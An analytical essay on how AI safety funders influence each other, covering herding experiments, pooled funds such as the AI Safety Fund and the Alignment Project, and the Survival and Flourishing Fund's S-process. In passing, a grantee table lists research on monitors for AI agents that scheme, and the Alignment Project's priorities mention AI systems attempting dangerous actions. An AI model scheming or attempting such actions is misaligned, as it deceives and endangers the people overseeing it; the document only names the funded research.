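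When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. As the range of answers narrowed, the true answer also tended to end up nearer its edge. Someone who asked 12 such people for advice would therefore hear more agreement and confidence, but get little improvement in the collective answer.

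Lorenz and colleagues note that the group's average did improve slightly, but they attribute this to a quirk of their questions. For example, Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006. A typical first guess was slightly too low, at about 174, but a few enormous guesses pulled the simple average up to 838. Students who saw averages like this raised their answers and came closer to the truth by luck.

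Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more encouraging result. They put 1,040 internet volunteers into groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. In 13 of the groups, everyone was equally well connected, and each person saw the average answer of four others and could revise their own twice.

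| Equally connected groups | Before seeing other answers | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the group's average | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Average error of individuals | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Spread of answers | 0.96 | 0.55 |

The unit is the standard deviation of people's first answers to each question. The average improved in 12 of the 13 groups. It hardly changed in control groups, whose members revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

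The average improved because people whose first answers were further from the truth tended to change them more, even when comparing those equally far from their neighbours' average. The more accurate people changed their answers less and pulled the others towards them. The correlation between initial error and size of revision was modest (0.25), and so was the benefit. The error of the average fell by 11%, while the spread of answers fell by 43%.

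The two experiments therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, people's answers moved much closer together while the group's average improved slightly or not at all. In the data from Becker and colleagues, the average was off by 0.70 before anyone saw another answer. If 40 people's errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, their average would typically have been off by less than 0.2. Most of the error was therefore shared from the start, so keeping people apart would not have removed it.

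### Better judges, fewer chances

A simple equation explains how individuals can improve while their group does not. For any set of estimates,

(average estimate − truth)² = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates

If people's estimates move closer together and their average stays the same, individuals must become more accurate on average. This is awkward for funders who make separate decisions, because copying each other's estimates can make their own more accurate.

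Suppose a project's true value is 100 on some scale, and each of four funders will pay for it if they think it is worth at least 95. They share their estimates, and each funder then moves their own estimate three-quarters of the way towards the group's average.

| | Funder 1 | Funder 2 | Funder 3 | Funder 4 | Average | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 70 | 80 | 120 | 80 | 1,050 |
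| After | 72.5 | 77.5 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 441 |

Comparing notes has made Funders 1, 2 and 4 more accurate and left Funder 3 unchanged. The typical funder is now much closer to the truth, and the group's average is no worse. But the project has lost its grant, because Funder 4 was the only one willing to pay for it and no longer is.

If the project's true value had been 80, the same conversation would have prevented a mistaken grant. So whether convergence helps depends on whether mistaken grants or mistaken rejections are more common and more harmful. Convergence does the most harm when the average funder undervalues a kind of project, as Coefficient Giving did when it was slow to fund technical safety research. In that case, it is worth keeping the funders who disagree with the average.

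### One person at the centre

Becker and colleagues also tested 13 groups of 40 people with one person at the centre. The central person saw the average of everyone else's answers, while the others saw only the central person's answer.

In these groups, the change in average error depended on the central person's first answer. The error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, but rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. This happened for 27 of the 57 usable estimates.

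Choosing a better central person would have been hard, because people who did well on one kind of question were hardly any more likely to do well on another (the correlations were below 0.05). Skill at grantmaking probably carries over between projects better than skill at counting sweets does, but it is unclear how much better.

AI safety funding looks somewhat like these groups when many small funders watch Coefficient Giving and infer a lot from its decisions. Following it helps them when it is right about a project, but may spread its mistake when it is wrong. The central people in the experiment became more accurate after seeing everyone else's average, so a large funder may have as much to learn from small funders as they do from it.

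### Companies, governments and small donors

Real donors are harder to study because researchers can rarely randomize what each donor hears. *Mimetic Processes Within an Interorganizational Field* (Galaskiewicz and Wasserman, 1989) examined company donations to nonprofits in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Companies tended to give more to a nonprofit if their staff personally knew the chief executives or giving officers of other companies that had already funded it.

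This is the closest parallel to professional grantmakers who all know each other. It fits with copying, but giving officers who know each other may instead have similar tastes or pass on useful facts about a nonprofit's work. Donation records don't show whether an officer supported a shelter after learning that it is well run or only because a friend supported it.

Frot and Santiso (2011) looked for the same behaviour among governments in *Herding in Aid Allocation*. They adapted a method from stock market research to test whether donors increase or cut aid to the same country at the same time more often than chance would explain, and found that they do. This doesn't prove herding, because a war, an earthquake or a change of government can also give many donors the same good reason to act at once.

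Small donors sometimes give less when they learn what others have given. *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns* reports this effect in campaigns nearing their end, using data from the fundraising website JGive and two experiments with students in San Diego. Donors may have felt less needed. Foundations may likewise hold back from a project that already has several backers. News of other grants can therefore attract money to a project or drive it away, and a funder who stays out after hearing such news has not necessarily lost confidence in the project.

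### When seeing other opinions helps

In Becker and colleagues' experiment, groups became more accurate after seeing other opinions because the people who knew least changed their minds most. That requires people to have some sense of how much they know, and it can fail when a wrong answer looks obviously right. In the laboratory experiments in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people who at first answered "I am not sure" learned more from others than people who were confidently wrong, and groups easily went wrong on questions with a single tempting wrong answer.

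Some grant decisions are probably like this. A grantmaker who overrates an applicant with an impressive CV will feel confident in that judgment, and colleagues will probably agree.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four sets of experimental data from 2,885 people. It concluded that the shape of the network connecting people cannot by itself predict whether social influence will help, because the effect also depends on how their first estimates are distributed. Giving every funder an equal voice therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions, because if most of them start with the same bias, they may agree more firmly on the wrong answer.

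*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* describes an experiment suggesting that people conform more when they are looking after their own interests, which makes the group's decisions worse. An evaluator who wants a good personal record has reason to hear what everyone else thinks before deciding, even if the group would learn more from an independent opinion.

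Grantmaking also lacks the feedback that these experiments had. A guess at the number of sweets in a jar can be checked against a count, but a grant for AI safety research may take years to show results, and a rejected project may never show any. Funders therefore have few chances to learn which of them should keep to their own judgment and which should defer. Without that knowledge, they may defer to whoever is most famous or most certain, as the medical reviewers may have done.

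Funders, however, can do more than exchange scores. They can ask for reasons, argue, and check each other's facts, none of which the medical reviewers could do. Discussion could correct errors that exchanging scores would only spread, but it could also give a confident or senior person more influence than they would have through an anonymous score.

The evidence is strongest that experts change their opinions when they see other people's, even if those opinions are anonymous and come without reasons. A funder who must make one decision alone will usually do better after hearing what others think. For a group that averages its members' scores, sharing opinions may help or hurt a little. The risk is greatest for projects that need only one willing funder, because a conversation that makes funders more accurate on average can also dissuade the only one who would have paid. How often this happens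 in AI safety is unknown, and finding out would require funders to record their opinions before they talk to each other.

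## Pooled funds: one pot of money and one selection process

Funders who compare notes can still disagree and spend their money differently. Contributors to a pooled fund give up that freedom over the money they put in. In return, they get bigger calls for proposals, specialist reviewers and one application form instead of many. But a project that the pool rejects usually loses its chance at all of that money.

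### Where the separate judgments go

Most pools work in roughly the same order.

1. Contributors pay in. Each one judges the pool's purpose, its manager and perhaps the other backers, but no projects yet.
2. Somebody sets the topics and the eligibility rules. This can be the contributors together, the manager, or one contributor who leads the pool.
3. Staff screen the applications and drop most of them.
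4. Reviewers score the rest.
5. A manager or board signs off the grants, and staff finish the due diligence.
6. The manager reports back, and each contributor decides whether to pay in again.

Contributors judge separately at the first and last steps, but the steps in between produce a single list of grants. A pool can often afford better reviewers than any contributor could hire alone. Those reviewers may disagree with each other at step 4, but their scores are combined into one decision.

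The loss at step 2 is easy to overlook because it produces no rejections. If ten funders each ran their own call, a researcher whose idea didn't fit one funder's topics could try another. When the ten share one call, that researcher may never apply.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded to work on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In October 2023 the four companies set up the AI Safety Fund with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (whose contribution the Forum now lists under Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn. The eight backers committed over $10m, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

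At the launch, they decided that the fund would mainly pay for new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems, and the Forum counted the fund towards that promise. An outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, would run the fund, advised by a committee of independent experts, experienced grantmakers and people from AI companies.

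Rival companies have a good reason to pay for such research through a pool. A researcher who tests Anthropic's models with Anthropic's money depends on the company whose product is being tested. With eight backers, half of them outside the industry, no single company can punish an unwelcome result by cutting off the money. But the four companies still share some interests, and it suited them all that the fund would not pay for research on unreleased models. Projects had to study versions of models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

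That first round, in April 2024, went to researchers the fund had approached, and an update on its grantmaking followed in November. The round probably funded two sets of test questions described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. SecureBio wrote 322 questions, with photographs and micrographs, to test whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

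The second round was open to all. In November 2024 the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity and cybersecurity. It planned to make 8 to 10 grants of $350,000 to $600,000, according to the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity. A month later, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents offered grants of up to $500,000 for work on authenticating AI-generated media and on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. No project could last more than a year.

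Eleven of more than 100 proposals won, and the winners received over $5m between them, or about $450,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named them in December 2025:

| Subject | Grantees and projects |
|---|---|
| AI agents | Apollo Research (monitors for agents that scheme), SecureBio (whether agents can do tasks that enable large-scale harm), University of Toronto (sanctions among agents), Institute for Decentralized AI (oversight of networks of agents) |
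| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois (agents that use computers), Morgan State University (people working with and without AI), Nemesys Insights (a benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people) |
| Biosecurity and laboratory science | California Institute of Technology (detecting protein-based threats), Faculty AI (automated red-teaming), FutureHouse (benchmarks for AI that designs experiments) |
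| Language models in general | FAR.AI (the gap between safety measures and attackers) |

SecureBio and Nemesys had both worked for the fund before. The round used about half of the original money.

### When the companies' own body took over

The last applications for that round were due in January 2025, more than ten months before the Forum named the winners. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund itself.

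In its own accounts, the Forum says a new manager was needed because Meridian closed, which doesn't explain why the Forum should take the role. A notice on the AI Safety Fund's website, which survives in an undated copy, gave a fuller reason, crediting the Forum with "unique value through its close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and the ability to match research spending to new safety priorities.

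The connection could well make the research more useful, because people who talk to developers regularly are likely to know which tests the companies lack and which they would run. But it also ends the separation that Meridian provided. In its 2024 calls, the fund assured applicants that it was "independent of its funders" and that criticizing those funders would not rule out a grant. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page used to describe the fund as "administered independently", but the Forum now describes itself there as managing the fund directly.

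Applicants in the second round therefore wrote their proposals for an administrator that didn't sell AI models, and the Forum, which AI companies had founded, announced the winners. The Forum credits a "rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers or say whether they finished before Meridian left.

The change also gave the contributors unequal roles. None of the eight ran the fund under Meridian, but four now run it through their own association. Tallinn and the three philanthropic backers remain outside that association.

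This does not show that the Forum has favoured its members. Several of the 2025 projects could embarrass them, such as the one on whether AI agents can carry out steps towards large-scale harm. A harder test would be whether the Forum would fund a proposal likely to damage one particular member, but outsiders seldom hear about proposals that a fund turns down.

The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. By 1 November 2026, Manifund had found no new grantees or other news from the fund that year and thought it was winding down. Two rounds may have used up most of the money, so we can't infer much from the lack of news about how the new management would choose grantees.

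### The Alignment Project

A contributor can also lead a pool, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does with the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. AISI names fifteen other backers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Canadian and Australian government bodies, and several venture and philanthropic funds. OpenAI's £5.6m is about a fifth of the £27m total.

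As leader, AISI published the research priorities, with outside advisers to guide the focus. The priorities address two problems: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

Selection in the first round went as follows, according to UK AISI and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

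| Stage | Who judged | Proposals that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | | over 800 |
| Short proposals | AISI's research sponsors, after eligibility checks | 101 |
| Full proposals | A separate expert panel, then a selection board | 60 |

The research sponsors are AISI's own specialists. After shortlisting, each sponsor spent several weeks helping applicants improve their proposals and then stayed off the final panel, so that nobody would judge a proposal they had helped to write. That rule is sensible, but about 94% of the rejections came earlier, when the sponsors reviewed quality. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist. The final panel, which had the most independent reviewers, therefore never saw most of the proposals.

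Applicants also had to meet all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. This rule protects the pool from obvious failures, but it can also exclude a brilliant idea from an unproven team that a funder more willing to take risks might have supported.

Contributors kept some independent judgment. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria, and only some accept for-profit applicants. One funder might therefore back a proposal that the others had declined. However, this right applies in the second stage, after shortlisting, so it could help few of the roughly 700 proposals already eliminated.

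Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, advises the project on its direction, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, was among the first 60 grantees. This isn't evidence of favouritism, since the organisers said they would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage on and that advisers guide the research focus rather than choose grantees. But in a small field, the people who know enough to define the topics often want to work on them too.

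When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the grantees, it expected to open another round in summer 2026. According to its *The Alignment Project*, AISI now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant programmes. One organisation's change of plan thus closed a funding route that sixteen backers had used. They can still give elsewhere, but those without research staff would need to hire some or find another pool.

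### Who may pay in and who chooses the topics

The Astralis Foundation deals with conflicts of interest by restricting who may contribute to its pooled fund, Shared Horizons. The fund has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. According to Manifund, it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. Astralis finds its own grantees and accepts no unsolicited requests. It concentrates on AI safety in Asia, including China, and in Europe, and is considering work on oversight of AI companies.

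The rule makes Astralis a more credible funder of that oversight work than a pool that includes OpenAI's money. But it could also exclude a lot of money, because many of the people who may soon have large sums to give away work at Anthropic, and Astralis could not accept donations from them while they work there. The rule also doesn't protect against errors of judgment, since a dozen donors with no ties to the industry would still all rely on one team's decisions.

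Google has a much more central role in a 2026 call for research on the safety of many AI agents interacting with each other. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) are offering up to $10m, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Three papers inspired the call, and the first came from Google DeepMind, according to the Technion's notice for applicants, *Schmidt Sciences* (2026).

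DeepMind employs some of the leading researchers on the subject, so its paper is a reasonable starting point. But a group with a quite different view of how agents might go wrong may find that its idea doesn't fit, and money from five organisations is then unavailable to it. The call closed in August, and by November the funders had not announced any awards. Funders in a joint call can share topics and an application form while each picks its own grantees, so such a call may leave them more independent than a full pool would.

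Humanity AI is a $500m, five-year effort that ten US foundations, including MacArthur, Omidyar Network and Packard, announced in October 2025. Members make some grants themselves towards shared aims and put other money into a common fund. The effort is mostly about AI's effects on democracy, education, work and culture, so it overlaps only partly with AI safety.

| Pool | Contributors | Who sets the topics | Who reviews | Conflict rules |
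|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, to mid-2025 | Four AI companies, three philanthropic backers, Tallinn | Backers in outline, then the fund in its calls | Meridian's grant evaluators | Conflict policy for applicants; criticism of backers no bar |
| AI Safety Fund, since then | The same | Frontier Model Forum | Not named | Not given |
| Alignment Project | At least 16 governments, companies and funds | AISI, with outside advisers | AISI sponsors, then a separate panel and board | Sponsors stay off the final panel |
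| Shared Horizons | Over a dozen donors | Astralis | Astralis | No money from AI companies, their staff or governments |
| Multi-agent call | Google DeepMind, Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Cooperative AI Foundation | The partners, starting from three papers | Not given | Not given |

Pools can also influence how contributors spend the rest of their money. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes how the fund keeps its partners up to date on AI and helps them form joint strategies. Foundations new to the subject gain a lot from this. But if eighteen foundations learn about AI from the same source, their separate grants may also start to look alike.

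### The same five judges with one pot or five

A pool with many independent reviewers still reduces the number of chances a project gets. Suppose five people assess small projects. Each wrongly rejects a good project 40% of the time and wrongly approves a bad one 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. A project needs only one approval if each person controls a separate fund, but three if they sit on a pool's panel and decide by majority.

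| | Five separate funds | One pool, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| A good project gets nothing | 1% | 32% |
| A bad project gets money | 67% | 6% |

The judges are equally skilled and independent in both columns, and only the decision rule differs. The pool is far better at stopping bad projects but far worse at finding all the good ones. The difference would be smaller in practice, because each separate fund would have only a fifth of the money and couldn't approve as many projects.

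The better arrangement therefore depends on how much harm a bad grant could do. If it would only waste $50,000, giving every good project five chances at funding may be worth the waste. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, a single strict decision looks much better. This favours the AI Safety Fund's approach to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where applicants had to explain how they would handle dangerous findings. The case for a single decision is weaker for the mathematics and economics that the Alignment Project also funds, because failed projects in those fields seldom harm anyone.

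A pool can give some rejected proposals a second chance by passing them on to other funders. The AI Safety Fund asked applicants for permission to show particularly strong proposals to other philanthropists. The Alignment Project gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so they had little guidance when they approached the next funder.

### When a pool adds a judge

Pooling loses independent judgments only when contributors would otherwise have made their own. OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences could assess alignment research themselves, but a family foundation with no AI staff probably couldn't, and might have copied Coefficient Giving's grants. If that foundation joins a pool whose reviewers form their own views, the field gains an independent judgment.

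That gain shrinks the more often the pool's reviewers make the same mistakes as the largest funder. If the pool and the funder each wrongly reject 60% of good projects, as in the earlier example, a pool that judges independently cuts the share that get nothing from 60% to 36%. If the pool instead copies the funder's verdict on half the projects and judges the rest independently, the share falls only to 48%.

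The Alignment Project seems to reach beyond Coefficient Giving's usual circle. Coefficient is not among its named backers, government scientists did much of the selection, and applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The grantees include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour. When OpenAI joined, its vice president of research, Mia Glaese, said one reason was the need for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

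But the separation is only partial. One of the project's advisers, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, and Coefficient has given Redwood more than $70m over two years. Coefficient is also one of the main supporters of FAR.AI, which won money from the AI Safety Fund. That overlap may reflect good judgment, shared contacts or both.

Some contributors also fund more than one pool. Schmidt Sciences pays into the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each support the first two. This overlap is less likely to repeat errors of judgment across pools if the contributors leave the choices to different reviewers. The larger risk is financial, because several pools could shrink at once if AI companies' fortunes fall.

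Pooling helps small donors most, and they give up the least independence by doing it. In 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5m, an average of about $690 each, to the Emerging Challenges Fund, which the donor adviser Longview runs to address risks from AI and other new technologies. It would make no sense for each of them to study an organisation's budget, track record and chances of finding money elsewhere, so Longview's grantmakers did it for all of them and made six grants.

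Longview is now closing that fund. Longview's private funds remain open to donors who give more than $100,000, so the closure mostly shuts out people who give too little to get personal advice. These smaller donors can still fund individual projects on Manifund.

The Long-Term Future Fund, another pool that took small donations, closed in August 2026. Until 2024 it gave $5m to $6m a year in 100 to 200 grants, many of them for small projects that needed only one funder. By 2025 that had dropped to 20 grants worth $1.2m. Its outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on friction within their parent organisation over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. Funders can therefore lose a pool's judgment for reasons unrelated to how good that judgment was.

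Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also accepts donations and makes small grants, but it has one full-time employee and had published no grants by November. BlueDot Impact's fast grants now fund some of the same kinds of work. The old fund left its successor about $0.9m and is spending another $2.8m on existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons keeps each funder's ranking separate.

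## Combining separate rankings: the S-process and Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) keeps each evaluator's list separate, unlike a pooled fund, and uses software to divide the money between the lists. A project can therefore get a grant because one evaluator thinks highly of it, even if the others would have given it nothing.

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, runs a version that any funder can join.

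### From opinions to grants

The S-process has six main steps.

1. The funder chooses the evaluators. For the 2021 round, Jaan Tallinn wanted a variety of perspectives and left part of the choice to chance.
2. Each evaluator draws a marginal value function for every project they assess, which is a curve stating how much good each further dollar would do. In 2021 the software had three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
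3. The evaluators read each other's notes, question applicants, argue in meetings and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, stating how useful it would be to let each of them direct more money.
5. The software lets the evaluators take turns. On each turn, it gives a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) to the project whose next dollar that evaluator values most. The project then moves along everyone's curve, so its next dollar is usually worth less to all of them.
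6. The funder makes final adjustments and pays.

The funder can simulate many ways of dividing the money before choosing one. Evaluators don't know their budgets until the end, so each needs a ranking that makes sense for both small and large budgets.

### Taking turns or averaging

Suppose Evaluators A and B each direct $100,000 and score three projects by how much good a dollar would do.

| | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
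|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Evaluator B | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6 |

If the funder goes by the average, Z gets all $200,000. If the evaluators take turns, A gives $100,000 to X, B gives $100,000 to Y, and Z gets nothing. This assumes each project can absorb the money without its scores falling much.

Turn-taking looks worse here by both evaluators' own scores. A thinks half the money did 10 units of good per dollar and the other half did none, for an average of 5. B's scores also average 5. Both would have preferred to give everything to Z, at 6 units per dollar, but neither gains by switching alone.

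The case for turn-taking is that the enthusiast often knows more than the sceptic. Suppose X is worth 10 if A is right and 0 if B is right. Money for X is a better bet than money for Z if A is right more than 60% of the time. That is plausible if A spent a week on the project and B gave it a zero after a glance, but less so if both studied it equally carefully.

There is also reason to distrust enthusiasts, because if twelve people score a project, the highest score will probably be too high. It tends to come from whoever overestimated the project most. Turn-taking allocates money based on such scores, so, as with several separate funds, one person's mistake can be enough to get a bad project funded.

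On the other hand, turn-taking doesn't require evaluators to use the same scale. If B multiplied every score by ten, the average would put Y far ahead and B would in effect decide alone. Turn-taking would still give the same result, because only the order of B's preferences matters.

The two methods differ less when there is plenty of money. Suppose the evaluators have equal budgets and every score above zero falls by 3 points for each $50,000 a project receives.

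| Total to give | Method | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | Averaging | $0 | $0 | $16,000 |
| $16,000 | Turn-taking | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| $300,000 | Averaging | $113,000 | $113,000 | $73,000 |
| $300,000 | Turn-taking | $122,000 | $122,000 | $56,000 |

With $300,000, both methods reach everybody's second choices. The 2021 round was like this. Any one evaluator would have returned a large part of the $9.6m for lack of projects worth funding, and the group spent nearly all of it only by combining their lists. By 2026 there were many more good applicants, so the choice of method probably mattered more.

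### What happened to $34m in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve evaluators recommended that Tallinn make $34.33m in grants. Six formed the Main Track, and three each formed the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, which applicants could ask to consider their work.

Of the 88 grants, 33 drew on only one of the three tracks. None of these would have won a majority in an ordinary vote among the tracks. They averaged about $166,000, compared with $525,000 for the rest, and made up 16% of the money.

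Many larger grants also depended mostly on one track. Another 18 grants got at least 90% of their track money from a single track. Together, these 51 grants account for 48% of the total. Only nine grants drew on all three tracks.

| Grantee | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
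| PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour in living and social systems | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

These figures show that the evaluators' rankings still differed after all their discussions, but they exaggerate the size of the differences. Suppose evaluator A scores two projects at 10 and 9.9, and evaluator B scores them at 9.9 and 10. All of A's money will go to the first project and all of B's to the second, even though A and B almost agree.

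For the same reason, a zero is not necessarily a rejection. If the Freedom Track has already given a project most of what it needs, more funding for that project is worth less to the Main Track, which may spend its money elsewhere. Some evaluators may also not have looked closely at the project. The published sums don't distinguish these cases from a rejection.

MIRI is the most striking case in the table, but it has a simpler explanation. Two of the six Main Track evaluators were Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares, its president, and the rules in 2021 barred evaluators from funding organisations with which they had a conflict of interest. The Main Track's small contribution may therefore show little about what the other four evaluators thought.

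The tracks also had different aims, so differences in funding may reflect different values rather than different judgments. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund says that evaluators often supported applications outside their own track. The Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99m, while applications that asked for that track's attention received only $11.82m in total, so at least $2.1m of the evaluators' recommendations must have gone to other applicants.

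At least two evaluators publicly opposed the $667,000 recommended for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, and at least one publicly opposed the $30,000 recommended for Zig Zag Technology, but both recommendations stood. The S-process is meant to favor "funding things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" ("Recommender" is SFF's word for an evaluator).

The sums come from revised curves, so they cannot show how much disagreement the discussions removed. SFF's evaluators may share both the initial and final versions of their own inputs. Comparing the two would show how far evaluators moved towards each other and whether projects with one strong supporter lost the most. This would be some of the best evidence available on herding among AI safety funders.

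### A simulated evaluator who votes for the average

The last column of the table shows money from what SFF calls the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The software averages all the evaluators' curves, scaled to give each evaluator equal influence, and treats the result as another evaluator in the rotation. The funder decides how much money to direct through it.

The Synthetic Mean gives projects like Z another chance at funding. FAR.AI received $676,000 from the Synthetic Mean, more than any other grantee, but only $243,000 from the three tracks. GovAI received $431,000 from the Synthetic Mean and nothing from the Main Track. Many evaluators probably thought well of these organisations but preferred to spend their own share on something else.

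In 2025 the Synthetic Mean directed $3.58m, about 10% of the total, to 31 of the 88 grants. This seems a sensible hedge, though it cannot correct mistakes the evaluators share.

### Early grants and matching pledges

Before a round begins, one person acting alone can fund a project. SFF gives about 40 people, called speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to make fast "speculation grants". Their combined budget has grown from $4m to about $20m, according to Manifund. SFF deducts an early grant from whatever the round later recommends, and if the early grant was larger, the project keeps the difference. In 2025, seven projects kept a total of $0.59m this way.

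An unusual project has many chances at a speculation grant, because any one of forty people can approve it. But the programme also limits which projects reach the main round. A speculation grant guarantees a place in that round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. An evaluator can admit a project without a grant, but must then evaluate it. A project that appeals to none of the forty will therefore rarely reach the evaluators who might have disagreed with them.

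In 2025 SFF also introduced matching pledges. Applicants could ask Tallinn to match money from other donors instead of giving them a grant outright, and the algorithm raised the evaluations of those that did. Twenty-nine projects received pledges, worth $9.7m in total, or 28% of the round.

Applicants chose their own matching rates. GovAI accepted $0.25 for every dollar it raised elsewhere, so it needed to raise $2.78m to claim its full pledge of $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose $3 for every dollar and needed $90,000 to claim $270,000. Most of MIRI's recommendation, $1.392m of $1.607m, was a dollar-for-dollar pledge.

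With a pledge, one enthusiastic evaluator can't secure that part of the money alone, because a donor outside SFF must also agree. How much independent judgment this adds depends on the donor. Someone who gives because SFF has already approved the project adds much less than someone who has looked into it.

### Twice the money, the same number of evaluators

The 2026 Main Round was SFF's first with two funders. SFF recommended 115 grants totaling $63.13m, as last revised, with $34.10m from Tallinn and $29.03m from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share was almost the same as the total for the 2025 round, so Moskovitz seems to have added money without replacing any of Tallinn's.

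But the number of evaluators stayed at twelve. A second funder can give more weight to evaluators whom the first trusts less. If both trust the same evaluators, the second adds money but little independent judgment.

| | Evaluators | Directed in 2025 | Directed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $14.97m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $13.99m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $1.80m | $8.02m |
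| Synthetic Mean | none | $3.58m | $10.40m |

The three people on the Freedom Track directed nearly half of the 2026 money, or more than $10m each on average, while the six on the Main Track directed about $2.2m each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had originally set aside $10m to $20m for the Main Track and $2m to $4m for each of the other tracks.

The funders may have had good reasons to trust the Freedom Track so much. But the S-process preserves disagreement among evaluators only to the extent that funders spread their trust among them. If a funder gives all the money to one evaluator, the other eleven have no influence on that funder's grants.

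The organisers can also override an evaluator. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs SFF's rounds, and in September 2026 its head, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that it had not facilitated some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. Manifund reports that he said the round's process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". SFC was unwilling to work with people who advocate violence or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. These limits may be reasonable, but they apply to every evaluator's list at once, so if SFC misapplies them, no other evaluator can correct the mistake.

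### Too many applications and too little time

An evaluator who lacks time to form an opinion has to rely on someone else's. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the six Main Track evaluators, thought this was a serious problem in 2026. Stein-Perlman's *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) portrays the round as slow, confusing and hard on both applicants and evaluators.

SFF had told the evaluators to expect 30 hours of work. In one task, they had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. They then had to evaluate at least 50. Spending all 30 hours on those 50 would have allowed 36 minutes for each.

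Stein-Perlman did not read any application in full and said evaluators often used AI summaries. Evaluators who read the same summary may all miss the same weakness.

The software could cause shared errors too. Stein-Perlman expected several evaluators had left the settings for matching pledges at their default values, which might be wrong in the same direction for everyone. Another evaluator's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7m. After Stein-Perlman objected, that evaluator changed some of the curves. An evaluator from the same round suspected this criticism was about them and replied that the $1.7m figure made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism.

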